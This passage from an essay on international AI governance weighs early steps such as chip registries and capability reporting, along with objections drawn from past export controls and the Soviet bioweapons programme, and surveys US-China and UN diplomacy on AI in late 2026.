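The almost irreversible pathways all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a small portable drive. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, the developer cannot prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as training, even on very small clusters.

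Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act before they are sure they need to. The steps he recommends would not stop AI development. They include locating existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in few countries, and funding research on chip monitoring. Governments would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities, perhaps to inspectors stationed at the company, and start exchanging information with rivals.

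The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and "reversible" may be too optimistic a label for political problems, since New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. The advice also suits the hardware problems better than the permanent ones. Registering chips would not slow algorithmic progress or stop a company from training a dangerous model, but it would make a later ban on such training easier to enforce. That is a good reason to take the easier steps early, though a ban might still come too late.

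### The case against acting early

Early rules can cover the wrong things. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept reaching that limit, so officials kept raising it. For civilian buyers in those countries, it rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. Before each increase, officials were spending effort on computers that anyone could soon buy in a shop. A compute threshold for AI could have the opposite problem and miss dangerous models that need little training compute.

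Governments could also abuse the controls. Under the MIRI plan they would track researchers and inspect private computing, and two of those governments would hold most of the power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a far greater threat to freedom. This will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Readers who think it is decades away or impossible will see a definite loss of liberty in exchange for protection from a speculative danger. The worry about abuse already has some basis, because the US government has taken two models offline with an export-control letter of doubtful legality.

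The objection about rivals has the best historical support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the programme's scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. At least for closed societies, this weakens Barnett's argument that a government would struggle to recruit many AI researchers unnoticed. It also supports the demand for inspections, since the convention had none and restrained only the countries that intended to comply.

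*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that a treaty may be unnecessary in the short term if export controls and very strong security keep frontier AI exclusive to the United States. The country could then slow its own developers without being overtaken by rivals. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

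Most of these objections apply much more strongly to a halt than to a chip register. A register reveals little about anyone's research, and a government can close it if the danger turns out to be small. But other early measures can defeat their own purpose. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated, but these controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which could end that concentration.

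### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about limiting compute. In September, they held the first AI dialogue of the year's trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

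*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after BIS filed its new rule on overseas data centres. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

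The main result was an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. Its scope is unclear from Bessent's comments in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but also spoke only of "major" operations. He added that American labs needed to keep their lead. Such an understanding restricts how armies use AI but does not limit which models either country can train.

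China says it wants broader rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss worldwide standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Because China is behind and short of chips, it has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so these statements are weak evidence of which inspections it would accept.

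Modest talks can lead to real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles nine years later, in 1972. MIRI's staged plan follows a similar path, but that pace may be too slow, because efficiency gains could use up the plan's safety margin in about four years. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the next opportunity is in December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.

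On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it. The UN can bring in countries that a deal between two powers would ignore, but the United States and China can each veto any Security Council attempt to enforce such a framework.

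A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
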